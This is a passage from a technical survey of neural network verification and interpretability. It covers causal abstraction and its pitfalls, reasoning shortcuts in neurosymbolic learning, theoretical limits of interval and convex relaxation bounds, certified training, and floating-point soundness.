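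A heuristic estimate has no such protection. Take the small network from the introduction, whose output spikes above 0.5 for one input in a thousand. Suppose an analyst computes the mean and variance of its output exactly, then assumes the output is normally distributed. The mean is 0.001 and the standard deviation about 0.026, so a value of 0.5 is 19 standard deviations away, and the estimated probability of exceeding it is around 10⁻⁸³. The analyst would see no sign of the error in the calculation. Testing the network on three thousand random inputs would expose it about 95% of the time.

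ARC accepts that this can happen. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher writes that a simple estimator in number theory "could have terrible performance" if its presumption of independence is false. ARC replies that such a failure always has a reason, and that an estimator given this reason as an argument will correct its estimate. In the small network, the reason is that three neurons switch on almost together and their weights cancel everywhere else.

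As a general principle this is hard to refute, since one can attribute any failure to a missing argument. ARC's "matching sampling principle" is a more testable version. According to its form for trained networks, an algorithm that tracks the training process can produce an adequate explanation in about the time training takes, and the resulting estimates are on average at least as accurate as those from sampling with the same amount of computation.

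Such an estimator may not assume that inputs it hasn't examined resemble those it has. ARC considers a network with n input bits whose average output, on a crude first argument, should be 0. If the estimator tries a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time, it should estimate the average as 100/2ⁿ, which is practically 0, whereas sampling would give 1. It may return 1 only after receiving an explanation of why the network always outputs 1. The rule is meant to keep people from trusting a network because it behaves well on the inputs they happen to check. However, without the explanation, the estimate can be much worse than the obvious guess.

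Both programmes therefore depend heavily on the explanation, and they differ most in whether it must be checked. The verifier for permutation networks checks an explanation against the weights, so a false one weakens the bound but leaves it valid. ARC's estimator need not be able to check its advice, and false advice could make the estimate wrong. ARC considers this acceptable as long as the advice comes from an algorithm that observed the whole of training. ARC also wants to observe training because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like that, no analysis of the finished network would find the mechanism.

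## Which readings of a network's activations count

Compact proofs and heuristic estimates both start from an explanation, which assigns meanings to parts of a network. An encoding map similarly assigns meanings to the network's states. The weights do not determine this map, so somebody has to choose it, but d'Avila Garcez and Odense show that the idea of a semantic encoding becomes trivial if any choice is allowed.

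### A railway timetable in four neurons

The four-neuron network from the introduction always settles in the state (1, 0, 1, 1), but it can encode either a railway timetable or the claim that no train ever runs, depending on the encoding map. To encode the timetable, written as a knowledge base in propositional logic, the map sends (1, 0, 1, 1) to the set of all models of the timetable and can send every other state anywhere. With only one stable state there is nothing to combine, so M(N) is exactly the set of models of the timetable, and the network is a semantic encoding of it.

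The philosopher John Searle raised the same problem in 1992 against the view that the mind is a kind of computer program. He said that the wall behind him implements WordStar, a word processor of the time, because a wall has so many physical states that some of them can be matched to the program's states. A big enough wall would implement every program. Saying that the brain implements a program would then not distinguish it from a wall.

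D'Avila Garcez and Odense recount several replies from philosophers. Some require the states to carry information about the outside world. The timetable fails this test, since the network would settle in the same state if the trains ran at other times. Others require the parts of the system to affect one another as the parts of the program do. Someone might label a wall's successive states as a run of WordStar, but pressing a different key would not have sent the wall through the states that the program would then require. Still others require the computation to be useful to the system, as perception is to an animal. D'Avila Garcez and Odense like this last reply because it suggests that an encoding matters when it bears on how well a network can learn its data. They concede that nobody has produced general conditions that an encoding map must meet.

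Requiring a reading to match the network's causal structure rules out the wall, but it doesn't always leave only one reading. A neuron that fires exactly when both its inputs fire computes "and" if firing means "true", but "or" if firing means "false" for the inputs and the output. Both readings match the causal structure, so we can choose between them only by knowing what the inputs mean.

### Swapping internal states

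Causal abstraction uses experiments to test the requirement of matching causal structure. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate it with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is "yes" if the objects match within both pairs or within neither. A natural algorithm checks whether the first pair matches (B₁) and whether the second pair matches (B₂), then compares the results.

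In a simplified version of their network, four inputs are each 0 or 1, and an output of 0 means "yes":

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄) and h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)
- y = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄) + max(0, h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂)

Under the proposed reading, B₁ is "match" when h₁ and h₂ are equal, and B₂ is "match" when h₃ and h₄ are equal. An intervention can test this. On input (1, 1, 1, 0), the first pair matches, the second doesn't, and y is 1, meaning "no". On input (1, 0, 0, 0), the first pair doesn't match, and (h₁, h₂) is (1, 0). The test copies these two values into the run on (1, 1, 1, 0) and lets that run continue. The algorithm predicts "yes", since neither pair now counts as matching, and y does become 0. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if such predictions hold for every permitted intervention. In practice, researchers report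 the share of swaps that give the predicted output, which they call interchange intervention accuracy.

In trained networks, groups of neurons rarely correspond this neatly to variables. When Geiger and other colleagues trained a network on this task, they found no groups of neurons that corresponded to B₁ and B₂, but they could find both variables after rotating the layer's activations. So the test now usually includes an alignment map, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. The experimenter swaps some of these coordinates and converts the result back. Distributed alignment search finds the map by gradient descent, adjusting it until the swaps produce the predicted outputs.

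*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions is not enough to locate the algorithm's variables in the network. The definition must also divide the coordinates into separate blocks, one for each variable. Even then, much still depends on what the alignment map is allowed to do before the division.

### When every algorithm fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the alignment map, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs it. The result covers swaps of states that real inputs can produce, which are the ones researchers use. It has five assumptions:

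- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts and digital images can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

None of these is implausible. The second holds almost surely for transformers with random weights if activations are exact real numbers. The third can fail in theory but seems to hold for language models in practice.

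Roughly, the theorem is true because a layer's activations identify the input, so a complicated enough map can compute from them whatever the algorithm would. After a swap, the map only has to convert back to some activations that yield the predicted output, and the third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. The map itself ends up carrying out the algorithm, which Sutter and colleagues describe as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem does not establish that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

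Their experiments show that people often can. They used small reversible networks as alignment maps, first on the task with two pairs. With linear maps, the swaps worked much less well in the third layer of a trained network than in earlier layers, which had seemed to show where the network stores its variables. With non-linear maps, the difference disappeared. Even in a network with random weights, the most complex map reached over 80% accuracy on a yes-or-no task where guessing is right about half the time.

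The second task was to complete sentences like "Ann and Bob went out, and Bob gave a book to". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. Non-linear maps aligned it perfectly with untrained language models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. These networks could not do the task, so the result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that they can. The largest network began to learn the task around training step 3,000:

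| Alignment map | Success of swaps in the largest network |
|---|---|
| Linear | follows the network's own performance, nearly perfect only at the end |
| Non-linear, 1 or 2 layers | perfect late in training |
| Non-linear, 4 layers | nearly perfect, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Non-linear, 8 layers | nearly perfect throughout, even before training |

Every map scored only about 50% on one algorithm, which copies the first object and computes the answer from it. Further tests suggested that the maps were too small rather than that the information was missing. Geiger and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that such contrived maps are hard to learn, but this reassurance applies only to that algorithm.

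### Restricting the map

The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps. The table gives some support for this, since only the linear map's score tracked what the network could do. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. Their linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network, so the maps may also have learned part of the task. An experiment that assumes linear encoding can't show that networks encode things linearly, and some small recurrent networks have been shown not to.

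One could instead allow any alignment map but penalise complicated ones. Researchers argued for years about doing this for probes, which are small programs trained to read a property off a network's activations. They proposed measuring how much a probe could memorise, or how long a description it needs, but never agreed on how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex probe. I see no reason to expect this question to be easier for alignment maps.

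Generalisation looks more promising. In the experiment with names, the learned maps carried over to new sentences, but the swaps mostly failed when those sentences used names absent from the map's training data. A good reading should still work after this sort of change. Geiger and colleagues cite one that did. In a task about whether a price lies between two numbers, variables located with linear maps helped to predict how a network would behave on variants of the task, such as prices in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

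Geiger and colleagues base a philosophical reply on generalisation. Suppose a circuit computes the final answer for the two pairs in a single step, D₂, and separately records whether the first pair matches, D₁, without ever using it. The circuit never compares the second pair. Yet D₁ and D₂ are equal exactly when the second pair matches, so there is a translation under which the circuit implements the algorithm with B₁ and B₂. Geiger and colleagues accept this consequence. The translation lets an experimenter control the circuit in the algorithm's terms, even if setting B₁ requires rewiring D₂, and they consider that enough for implementation. But not every implemented algorithm explains anything. If a child compares each pair and then compares the results, we can predict success on a new pair of arrows as soon as the child can tell up from down, but we can't make such a prediction for the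 single-step circuit.

This seems right to me, but it makes whether a reading counts depend on which new situations we care about. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions to differ between kinds of system and kinds of task. They also note that a perfect fit can be undesirable. Suppose a network treats one mismatched pair as a match. An algorithm with that exception built in fits perfectly, but by that algorithm the network has made no mistake. To say that the network misrepresents the pair, we have to prefer a simpler algorithm that fits slightly worse.

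### Parasite features

Linear maps are less safe than they looked. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a thought experiment about a language model that makes verbs agree with singular and plural subjects. An added neuron, g, records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything.

Suppose a coordinate g encodes gender, with −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman", and the network produces a plural verb when another coordinate, n, is above 0. Both subjects are singular, so let n be −0.5 for each. If we rotate the two coordinates by 45°, one of the new ones is (g + n)/√2. Copying this coordinate from "the woman" into "the man" raises both g and n by 1, so n becomes 0.5 and the network continues "the man" with "are". By the swap test, gender controls the number of the verb, although in this network only n does.

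A parasite feature, as Sutter and colleagues call it, joins a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. They prove that an invertible linear map can always join two such directions when the inputs separate cleanly enough, and that a similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions. In a language model with a billion parameters, they found a map that makes a subject's gender control the verb's number. The map is a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of just two coordinates.

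That feature is implausible, but the other case is more worrying because a published benchmark had proposed its variable, the carry in addition, as a plausible one. Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) adds two-digit numbers with 99% accuracy, and one might expect it to record whether to carry a one. If we replace the carry in 27 + 64 with the carry from 18 + 11, which is 0, the answer should change from 91 to 81. Rotations could not produce this effect, but the slightly richer maps could.

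Several checks suggest that this carry is a parasite too. Deleting the two coordinates lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. They may still contribute slightly, since deleting random pairs left accuracy at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13, and networks can sometimes compensate for deleted parts. The same trick could also make the "carry" change the answer by amounts other than 10. The geometry also differed from that of subject-verb agreement, where singular and plural subjects already lie in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. For the carry, all the inputs lie in a region where the answer stays the same, and the direction that separates them is perpendicular to the one that changes the answer. The network may still record the carry in some non-linear way that these maps missed.

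### The right answer from the wrong concepts

In all these cases the researcher picks the reading after training. In neurosymbolic learning the designer fixes it before training, by declaring which concept each output stands for. The network can still learn to use an output for something else, which is the reasoning shortcut mentioned earlier.

Suppose a network classifies two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1. The only training label is their "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A network that reads every digit correctly satisfies this rule, but so does one that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0, because inverting both digits doesn't change whether they differ. The second network has perfect fidelity even though both of its concepts are wrong. Using its outputs to compute "and" would give 1 for two zeros instead of 0.

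*A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) puts this in a formula. If β(c) is the answer that the rules give for concepts c, a shortcut comes from a relabelling α with

β(α(c)) = β(c).

The swap test doesn't expose such a shortcut because it compares only outputs. Copying the first concept from another run of the inverted network changes the answer exactly as the algorithm for "exclusive or" predicts.

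More information can exclude a shortcut. If the network reads each digit separately, the rule for "exclusive or" leaves two possibilities, the correct reading and the inverted one. One labelled digit or a suitable second rule can then decide between them. For example, if training also supplies the "and" of the digits, the inverted reading gives the wrong answer for two zeros. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) generalises this idea. It traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, proves when they can and cannot exist, and provides algorithms that check and repair a set of rules. A survey, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), is less encouraging about general guarantees and includes an impossibility result on bounding the risk of shortcuts.

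Where the data don't determine which reading is correct, the network should at least be uncertain. For two zeros, it should give probability 1/2 to (0, 0) and 1/2 to (1, 1). Many systems can't express this because they assign each digit an independent probability. If both probabilities are 1/2, (0, 1) and (1, 0) get 1/4 each, and the rule fails half the time. Training therefore pushes such a system to commit to one reading with no evidence for it. Remedies include training several networks to disagree, or letting the network output joint probabilities.

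### Readings that nobody put there

There is also evidence that some networks develop units with a logical meaning without being designed to. Belfiore, Bennequin and Giraud (2021), in *Logical Information Cells I*, trained small networks on simple tasks and plotted the activity of each hidden neuron, which ranges from −1 to 1. Many neurons had activities close to −1 or 1, so their sign ruled out some of the possible answers.

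In one task the network sees a red bar and a green bar on a line and decides whether they are disjoint, overlap partly, or lie one inside the other. It has three hidden layers and makes about 1% errors. Two of the 25 neurons in its last hidden layer settle the question between them:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Only remaining possibility |
|---|---|---|
| + (partial overlap, or green inside red) | + (disjoint, or green inside red) | green inside red |
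| + (partial overlap, or green inside red) | − (partial overlap, or red inside green) | partial overlap |
| − (disjoint, or red inside green) | + (disjoint, or green inside red) | disjoint |
| − (disjoint, or red inside green) | − (partial overlap, or red inside green) | red inside green |

The best evidence that Belfiore and colleagues found this logic rather than imposed it is that they often failed to find it, even in networks that did the task well. A reading that could fit any network would have fitted those too. In another task, the network had to decide whether an eye, a hand or both had made a movement. With three hidden layers, 18 of the last 25 neurons supported this kind of deduction, whatever the direction of the movement. But when a network had only two hidden layers and the researchers doubled the second from 25 neurons to 50, most of the logic disappeared. It also failed to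 develop properly when they coded the three answers as −1, 0 and 1 on a single output neuron, which treats the middle answer differently from the others.

Combining neurons' logical values with their outgoing weights provides a further check. For groups of three neurons that together determine the answer, this reproduces the classification, so the later part of the network does use those values.

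The meanings still depend partly on the observer. Belfiore and colleagues admit that their results depend on which propositions they chose to look for, since nobody could test them all. One of their readings also needed correcting. In an early version of the task with the bars, the red bar was always longer, and some neurons seemed to respond to places with red but no green. When the researchers swapped the colours, these neurons responded to green without red. They had been tracking the longer bar, and the training data could not have shown the difference.

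### What would settle it

A convincing test of a reading must be one that the reading can fail. At a minimum, the same search should find nothing in an untrained network, and nothing for an absurd algorithm, such as one that makes verbs agree with gender. Researchers should then keep the alignment map fixed while using it to predict the network's behaviour on new kinds of input or after further training. Deleting the supposed variable should make the network perform worse. Compact proofs provide a different kind of useful check, because a false explanation of the weights produces a poor bound.

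A reading that passes all these tests might still be an artefact. Trying the tests on systems whose workings are already known would show how often that happens, and *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) does something like this with simulated systems. It recommends keeping the blocks of variables separate, checking for causal influences that a map ignores, and intervening on several variables at once. According to the paper, these steps reduce the problem of contrived maps but don't remove it. The paper leaves open which valid abstractions are also good explanations.

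Researchers lack a theory of how training arranges information in a network. If such a theory implied, for example, that a certain kind of network must store its variables along straight lines, they could rule out other maps before looking at the results. They now choose the class of maps largely by habit and by what happens to work.

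## How much precision sound bounds lose

Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1332 for the small network from the introduction, whose output never exceeds 1. Linear bounds reduce this to 445, which is still useless. Better networks and verifiers might remove this much looseness, or it might be unavoidable for any fast and sound method. Theorems support each possibility, and they are compatible because they guarantee different things.

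### Networks that intervals bound tightly

The tightness of a bound depends on how a network computes its function as well as on the function itself. The two networks in Zhang and Bölcskei's example, ρ(x) − ρ(x − 1) and ρ(1 − ρ(1 − x)), where ρ is ReLU, compute the same function. When x lies in [0, 2], interval arithmetic on the first subtracts a value in [0, 1] from a value in [0, 2] and gets [−1, 2]. On the second, it gets [0, 1] for the inner neuron and [0, 1] for the output, which is the exact range.

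Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2020), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, used a similar pair of networks to introduce the question of whether a tightly bounded network always exists. They proved that one does, up to any tolerance, for networks with ReLU. Wang and colleagues extended the result to nearly all activation functions in use and named it the interval universal approximation theorem:

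*For every continuous function f on a closed and bounded region, and every tolerance δ > 0, there is a network such that, for every box B in the region, the network's interval bounds on B lie inside [l − δ, u + δ] and contain [l + δ, u − δ], where l and u are the minimum and maximum of f on B.*

The same network has to work for every box. If the box is a single point, the theorem reduces to the classical result that networks can approximate any continuous function.

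Wang and colleagues build the network in four steps:

1. Shift f so that its minimum is 0, and cut its range into horizontal slices of height δ/3.
2. Lay a fine grid over the region. For each box with corners on the grid, build an indicator, a group of neurons whose output is close to 1 inside the box and close to 0 outside the box and its immediate surroundings.
3. For each slice, add up the indicators of all grid boxes on which f lies above the slice. Pass the sum through a steep threshold, so that the result is close to 1 if any of these indicators is on and close to 0 if none is.
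4. Multiply each result by δ/3 and add them all up.

Suppose the slices have height 0.01 and f ranges from 0.5 to 0.7 on some input box. Interval arithmetic puts the thresholds close to 1 for nearly all slices below 0.5 and close to 0 for nearly all slices above 0.7. Only the slices in between are uncertain, so the total lies between about 0.5 and 0.7. The thresholds are essential because an input box can overlap many grid boxes. Without thresholds, interval arithmetic would compute the upper bound as if the indicators of all these boxes could be on at once, making it far too high.

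Each indicator needs only 4m + 2 ReLU neurons for m inputs, but the number of grid boxes grows exponentially with m. Ten grid steps per input give 55 possible intervals along each axis, so there are 3,025 boxes for two inputs and about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ for ten, and even a small image has hundreds of inputs.

Baader and colleagues infer from the theorem that if a complete verifier can certify an accurate network, then intervals can certify some other network that is about as accurate. A training run that fails to find such a network must therefore have used too small an architecture or a poor optimiser. However, a large enough architecture may be too large for any computer to store.

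Wang and colleagues also prove that, unless P = NP, no fast procedure can turn every network into an equivalent one with tight intervals. If one could, running the new network once on intervals would give the approximate range of the original. Approximating that range is NP-hard for networks with outputs between 0 and 1 if both ends must be estimated to within any tolerance below 0.5. A tolerance of 0.5 is trivial, because one can always answer 0.5 for both ends.

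### No exact network for the absolute value

The tolerance can be arbitrarily small but not zero. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) prove a theorem about this in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*. In the case of a single input variable, if a ReLU network gives the same output c at two different input values, then there is an interval strictly between those values on which the network's interval bounds include c.

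No ReLU network that computes |x| has exact interval bounds on every input interval. Any such network outputs 1 at both −1 and 1, so on some smaller interval between them its bounds include 1, although |x| is always below 1 there.

Interval arithmetic loses precision on the obvious network, ρ(x) + ρ(−x). Its two neurons have the values (1, 0) at x = 1 and (0, 1) at x = −1. The midpoint of these pairs, (0.5, 0.5), also sums to 1, but no input produces it. When x ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, each neuron ranges from 0 to 0.5, so interval arithmetic has to allow for both being 0.5 at once, and therefore for an output of 1. The general proof goes through an arbitrary network operation by operation and uses the same midpoint at each addition.

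This does not contradict the approximation theorem, because the quantifiers come in a different order:

- For every tolerance above 0, there is a network whose error stays within it on every box.
- For every network that computes |x|, there is a box on which the error is above 0.

The approximation theorem allows a different network for each tolerance. The construction grows as the tolerance shrinks, and no single finite network reaches the limit of zero tolerance.

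The same distinction matters for classification. Suppose the points −2, 0 and 2 have the labels "negative", "positive" and "negative". A network with one hidden layer can label every point correctly even after we move it by any distance below 1. But the output of such a network must cross 0 at −1 and at 1, so the interval bounds will include 0 for some input interval strictly between −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues conclude that interval bounds cannot prove any ReLU network robust for all distances below 1. For distances up to 0.99, however, the approximation theorem guarantees that there is a network we can prove robust with interval bounds.

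Mirman and colleagues offer their theorem as an explanation for the gap they saw on CIFAR-10, where the best certified accuracy was about 60% and the best ordinary accuracy was above 95%. This explanation isn't convincing, because the benchmark measures robustness to small changes of a fixed size, while the theorem concerns changes that reach the midpoint between two classes.

Their other theorem, which is harder to dismiss, concerns networks with a single hidden layer. The points lie at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating labels, and the network must output exactly 1 or −1 at each. If there are ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, interval analysis cannot prove any such network robust to changes of up to α at all of them. For α = 0.5, the limit is reached at nine points. One hidden layer is enough for ordinary approximation, so tight intervals require more of the architecture.

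### Relaxing one neuron at a time

Tighter relaxations give exact bounds for more functions. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* compares relaxations on piecewise linear functions of one variable. In the table, "yes" means that every function of that kind can be computed by some ReLU network for which the relaxation gives exact bounds on every interval.

| Relaxation | Functions that only rise or only fall | Convex functions | All functions |
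|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | yes | no | no |
| Triangle | yes | yes | left open |
| Many neurons of a layer jointly | yes | yes | yes |

With two variables, the triangle relaxation is inexact even for max(x, y), because no finite ReLU network that computes it has exact triangle bounds on every box. The proof uses a small area around a suitable point where x = y. In that area, each neuron is always on, always off, or switches exactly where x = y, so replacing the whole network with y + ρ(x − y) does not loosen the triangle bounds. The example with the bound of 1.5 showed that this simpler network has inexact bounds, so the original network does too.

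Salman and colleagues had already described a "convex barrier" for relaxations that treat each neuron separately. The natural response is to treat neurons jointly.

### Relaxing whole layers

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, study the tightest convex relaxation that works one layer at a time. It encloses the joint behaviour of all the neurons in a layer in the smallest possible convex region, however much computation that takes. Even this relaxation is incomplete, because for every convex input region with more than one point, and every number T, there is a ReLU network whose true minimum over that region is at least T higher than the lower bound the relaxation gives.

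Their proof needs only one input. For T = 1 and x between −1 and 1, the network amounts to

- u = ρ(x + 1) and v = ρ(x)
- y = 2|u − 1| + 2|v − 0.5|

where two further ReLU neurons compute each absolute value. As x rises from −1 to 1, the pair (u, v) moves in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 0), turns a corner, and continues to (2, 1). On this path y is never below 1. But any convex region that contains the path also contains the midpoint of its two ends, (1, 0.5), where y would be 0. The constraints on later layers cannot remove that point, because they relate only neighbouring layers and must allow every pair (u, v) in the region. The lower bound is therefore at most 0. Multiplying the output by T makes the error T.

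Relaxing several layers together also fails unless the relaxation covers the entire network at once. Suppose we jointly relax every group of consecutive layers that makes up 90% of the network. We can insert layers that copy their inputs between the layer that computes u and v and the layers that compute y, until no group includes both parts. This leaves the function unchanged but brings back the bad bound. Mao and colleagues extend the result to sigmoid and tanh networks, and have checked all their proofs in Lean.

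These theorems show that each relaxation gives loose bounds for some network, but they don't imply that it will do so for a given trained network.

### Rewriting the network or splitting the input

Mao and colleagues prove that exactness returns if we rewrite the network. Suppose its output y ranges from m to n on the input region. We then add two ReLU neurons and output

m + ρ(y − m) − ρ(y − n)

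instead. This leaves every value between m and n unchanged and clips anything outside. The two ReLU terms can never differ by more than n − m, and this remains true in the smallest convex region around them, so the relaxation returns exactly [m, n]. Each output needs only two more neurons.

The method requires knowing m and n, which the verifier was supposed to find. Mao and colleagues accept that the method isn't practical, but still present it as an ability that single-neuron relaxations lack. This comparison is misleading because the impossibility result for the maximum concerns exact bounds on every box, while the rewritten network is exact only on the region for which someone worked out m and n. For one known region, plain intervals are enough, because the network n − ρ(n − m − ρ(y − m)) clips y in the same way and its interval is [m, n] however loose the interval for y was.

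Joint relaxations have an advantage on the maximum, because the joint relaxation of y + ρ(x − y) described earlier is exact on every box.

The other remedy is to split the input region until each layer turns every piece into a convex set. In the example with u and v, one split at x = 0 is enough. On either side of 0, (u, v) traces a straight line, which is convex, so the lower bound becomes exactly 1.

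Branch and bound already splits the problem into pieces, usually with single-neuron relaxations. Mao and colleagues prove that their tightest relaxation, which treats each layer's neurons jointly, never needs more pieces in the worst case than branch and bound does, and sometimes needs far fewer. To find the exact range of a network that computes the largest of 20 numbers, branch and bound with a common single-neuron relaxation needs 2¹⁹ pieces (about half a million), while the joint relaxation needs one. But each joint bound can take much more computation, and nobody has a version of the tightest relaxation that is practical for large networks.

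### How a neuron encodes a yes-or-no choice

No relaxation is likely to make exact verification fast for all networks. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that finding a counterexample for a ReLU network is NP-complete, because such a network can encode a Boolean satisfiability problem.

Take the formula "(A or not B or C) and (not A or B or C)", and give the network an input between 0 and 1 for each letter. Its output is the sum of two kinds of terms:

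- For each letter, x − ρ(2x − 1). This equals the smaller of x and 1 − x, so it is 0 only when x is exactly 0 or 1.
- For each clause, a neuron that measures by how much the clause fails. For "A or not B or C" it is ρ(b − a − c), which is positive for inputs of 0 and 1 only if B is true and A and C are false.

No term is negative, so the output is 0 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. Each neuron ρ(2x − 1) is on when its letter is true and off when it is false, so the two states of the ReLU encode the two truth values. A verifier that can decide whether the output is always positive can also decide whether the formula has a model, which for arbitrary formulas of this kind is the standard NP-complete problem.

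A counterexample is easy to check. Specifying which neurons are on makes the network linear, so linear programming can find a matching input in polynomial time. Proving that no counterexample exists is the complementary problem, which is coNP-complete.

Smooth activation functions don't make the problem easier. With large enough weights, a sigmoid neuron's output jumps from near 0 to near 1 over a tiny range of inputs, so the neuron acts almost like a switch. Wang and colleagues use such switches to encode formulas in networks with sigmoid, tanh and many other activation functions. If the formula is satisfiable, the network's maximum is above 0.5 + δ; otherwise it is at most 0.5 − δ. Even a rough estimate of the maximum therefore shows whether the formula is satisfiable, so approximating the range is hard for every tolerance below 0.5.

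ReLU and sigmoid networks differ in how hard verification can get. A ReLU network has finitely many patterns of on and off neurons, which a verifier can in principle check one by one, but sigmoid neurons have no separate on and off cases. Wang and colleagues bound the difficulty by assuming that inputs have finite precision, so that one can write down a counterexample and run the network on it.

These results concern the worst case. The winner of the 2026 competition settled about 94% of the instances in the regular track, so networks that people want to verify are often much easier than those that encode puzzles.

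### Training for tight bounds

No fast verifier gives tight bounds on every network, but developers can train networks on which a particular verifier's bounds are tight. Certified training does this by including those bounds in the loss.

Ideally, the training loss for an image would be the worst loss over all permitted changes to it, but computing that exactly is as hard as verification. Adversarial training uses the worst change that an attack can find, which may underestimate the worst loss. It produces accurate networks that resist attacks well, but verifiers usually cannot certify them in a reasonable time. Early certified training used interval bounds, which may overestimate the worst loss. The resulting networks are easy to verify but much less accurate.

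The best current training methods combine attacks with interval bounds. Suppose an attack can reduce the lead of the correct label over another label to 2, while interval bounds guarantee only that the lead is at least −3. With a weight of 0.1 on the interval bound, training uses a lead of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−3) = 1.5. This number is neither a guaranteed bound nor the result of an actual attack, but that is acceptable because, as with differentiable logics, a verifier checks the finished network.

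Mao, Müller and colleagues (2024) report in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* that training with interval bounds consistently works better than training with more precise ones, even though interval bounds are the loosest. The usual explanation is that tighter relaxations make the loss less smooth and therefore harder to minimise.

Certification still comes with a large loss of accuracy. The table compares the two certified CIFAR-10 networks described earlier with an older result that Baader and colleagues quote as the best of its time.

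| Training | Largest change per pixel | Labels correctly | Proven correct under changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | above 95% | – |
| Certified, best known in 2020 | 8/255 | 49.5% | 32.0% |
| Certified, recent | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| Certified, recent | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |

A guarantee against changes of 2/255 therefore lowers ordinary accuracy by at least 11 percentage points, and one against changes of 8/255 lowers it by about 38. None of the theorems implies these figures or a minimum for them. At 8/255, both columns have improved since 2020, so at least part of the earlier loss came from flaws in the methods.

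Two papers from 2026 try to reduce the accuracy lost in making a network verifiable. Both use a teacher, a network of the same architecture that has already been adversarially trained. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trains the certified network, the student, to have internal activations similar to the teacher's. This significantly improves the trade-off between accuracy and certified robustness, and the student has far more certified robustness than its teacher. De Palma still describes the loss of accuracy as significant.

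In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) train a student network to match its teacher's outputs instead of its internal activations. The student receives an attacked image and learns to reproduce the probabilities the teacher gives for the original, while a separate loss term keeps the student's interval bounds tight. In a like-for-like comparison, this raised certified accuracy by up to 5.4 percentage points over matching internal activations.

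Both methods still use interval bounds. Mao, Zhang and Vechev suggest training with joint relaxations, since these can be exact for functions where no single-neuron method is. They leave this to future work, and tighter relaxations have done poorly in training so far, which is a reason to doubt that this will be easy.

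## Real-number theorems and finite-precision machines

Most of the theorems so far treat weights and activations as exact real numbers, but computers round nearly every result. Although the errors are usually tiny, a property proved for the real-valued network may not hold for the program that runs, and a logic that describes one may not describe the other.

### One sum, two answers

A floating-point number consists of a sign, a fixed number of binary digits and an exponent that places the binary point. In double precision, which has 53 digits, neighbouring numbers are about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart just above 1, but 2 apart just above 2⁵³ (about nine quadrillion). To add two numbers, the machine in effect finds the exact sum and rounds it to the nearest number in the format. If two are equally near, it takes the one whose last digit is 0. Results that are too large become infinity, and results too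 close to zero become 0.

The exact value of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is 1. A machine that works from left to right first computes 2⁵³ + 1, which lies halfway between two floating-point numbers and rounds to 2⁵³. Subtracting 2⁵³ then leaves 0. A machine that first subtracts 2⁵³ from 2⁵³ gets 0, then adds 1 and returns 1.

Every neuron computes a sum, often of thousands of products. A graphics processor divides the sum among many threads and may combine their partial sums in whatever order the threads finish, so the same program can give different outputs for the same input. The order of addition can also change with the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. Some libraries compute convolutions by a different method, such as a Fourier transform. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), the resulting discrepancies are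 large enough to invalidate many of the proofs that verifiers produce.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes theoretical soundness, where a verifier's bounds contain the output of the real-valued network, from practical soundness, where they contain every output the machine might return. Many verifiers handle rounding carefully, but only so that errors in their own calculations don't invalidate their bounds on the real-valued output. Running such a verifier in exact arithmetic would not make it practically sound, because its bounds would still be for the real-valued network rather than the one the machine runs.

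The difference appears even in sums of constants. To stay sound, interval arithmetic rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. For (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 it gives [1, 1], which contains the exact sum but misses the 0 that a machine can return if it adds the terms in a different order. For (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³, the first step gives [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 2] and the second gives [0, 2], which contains both 0 and 1.

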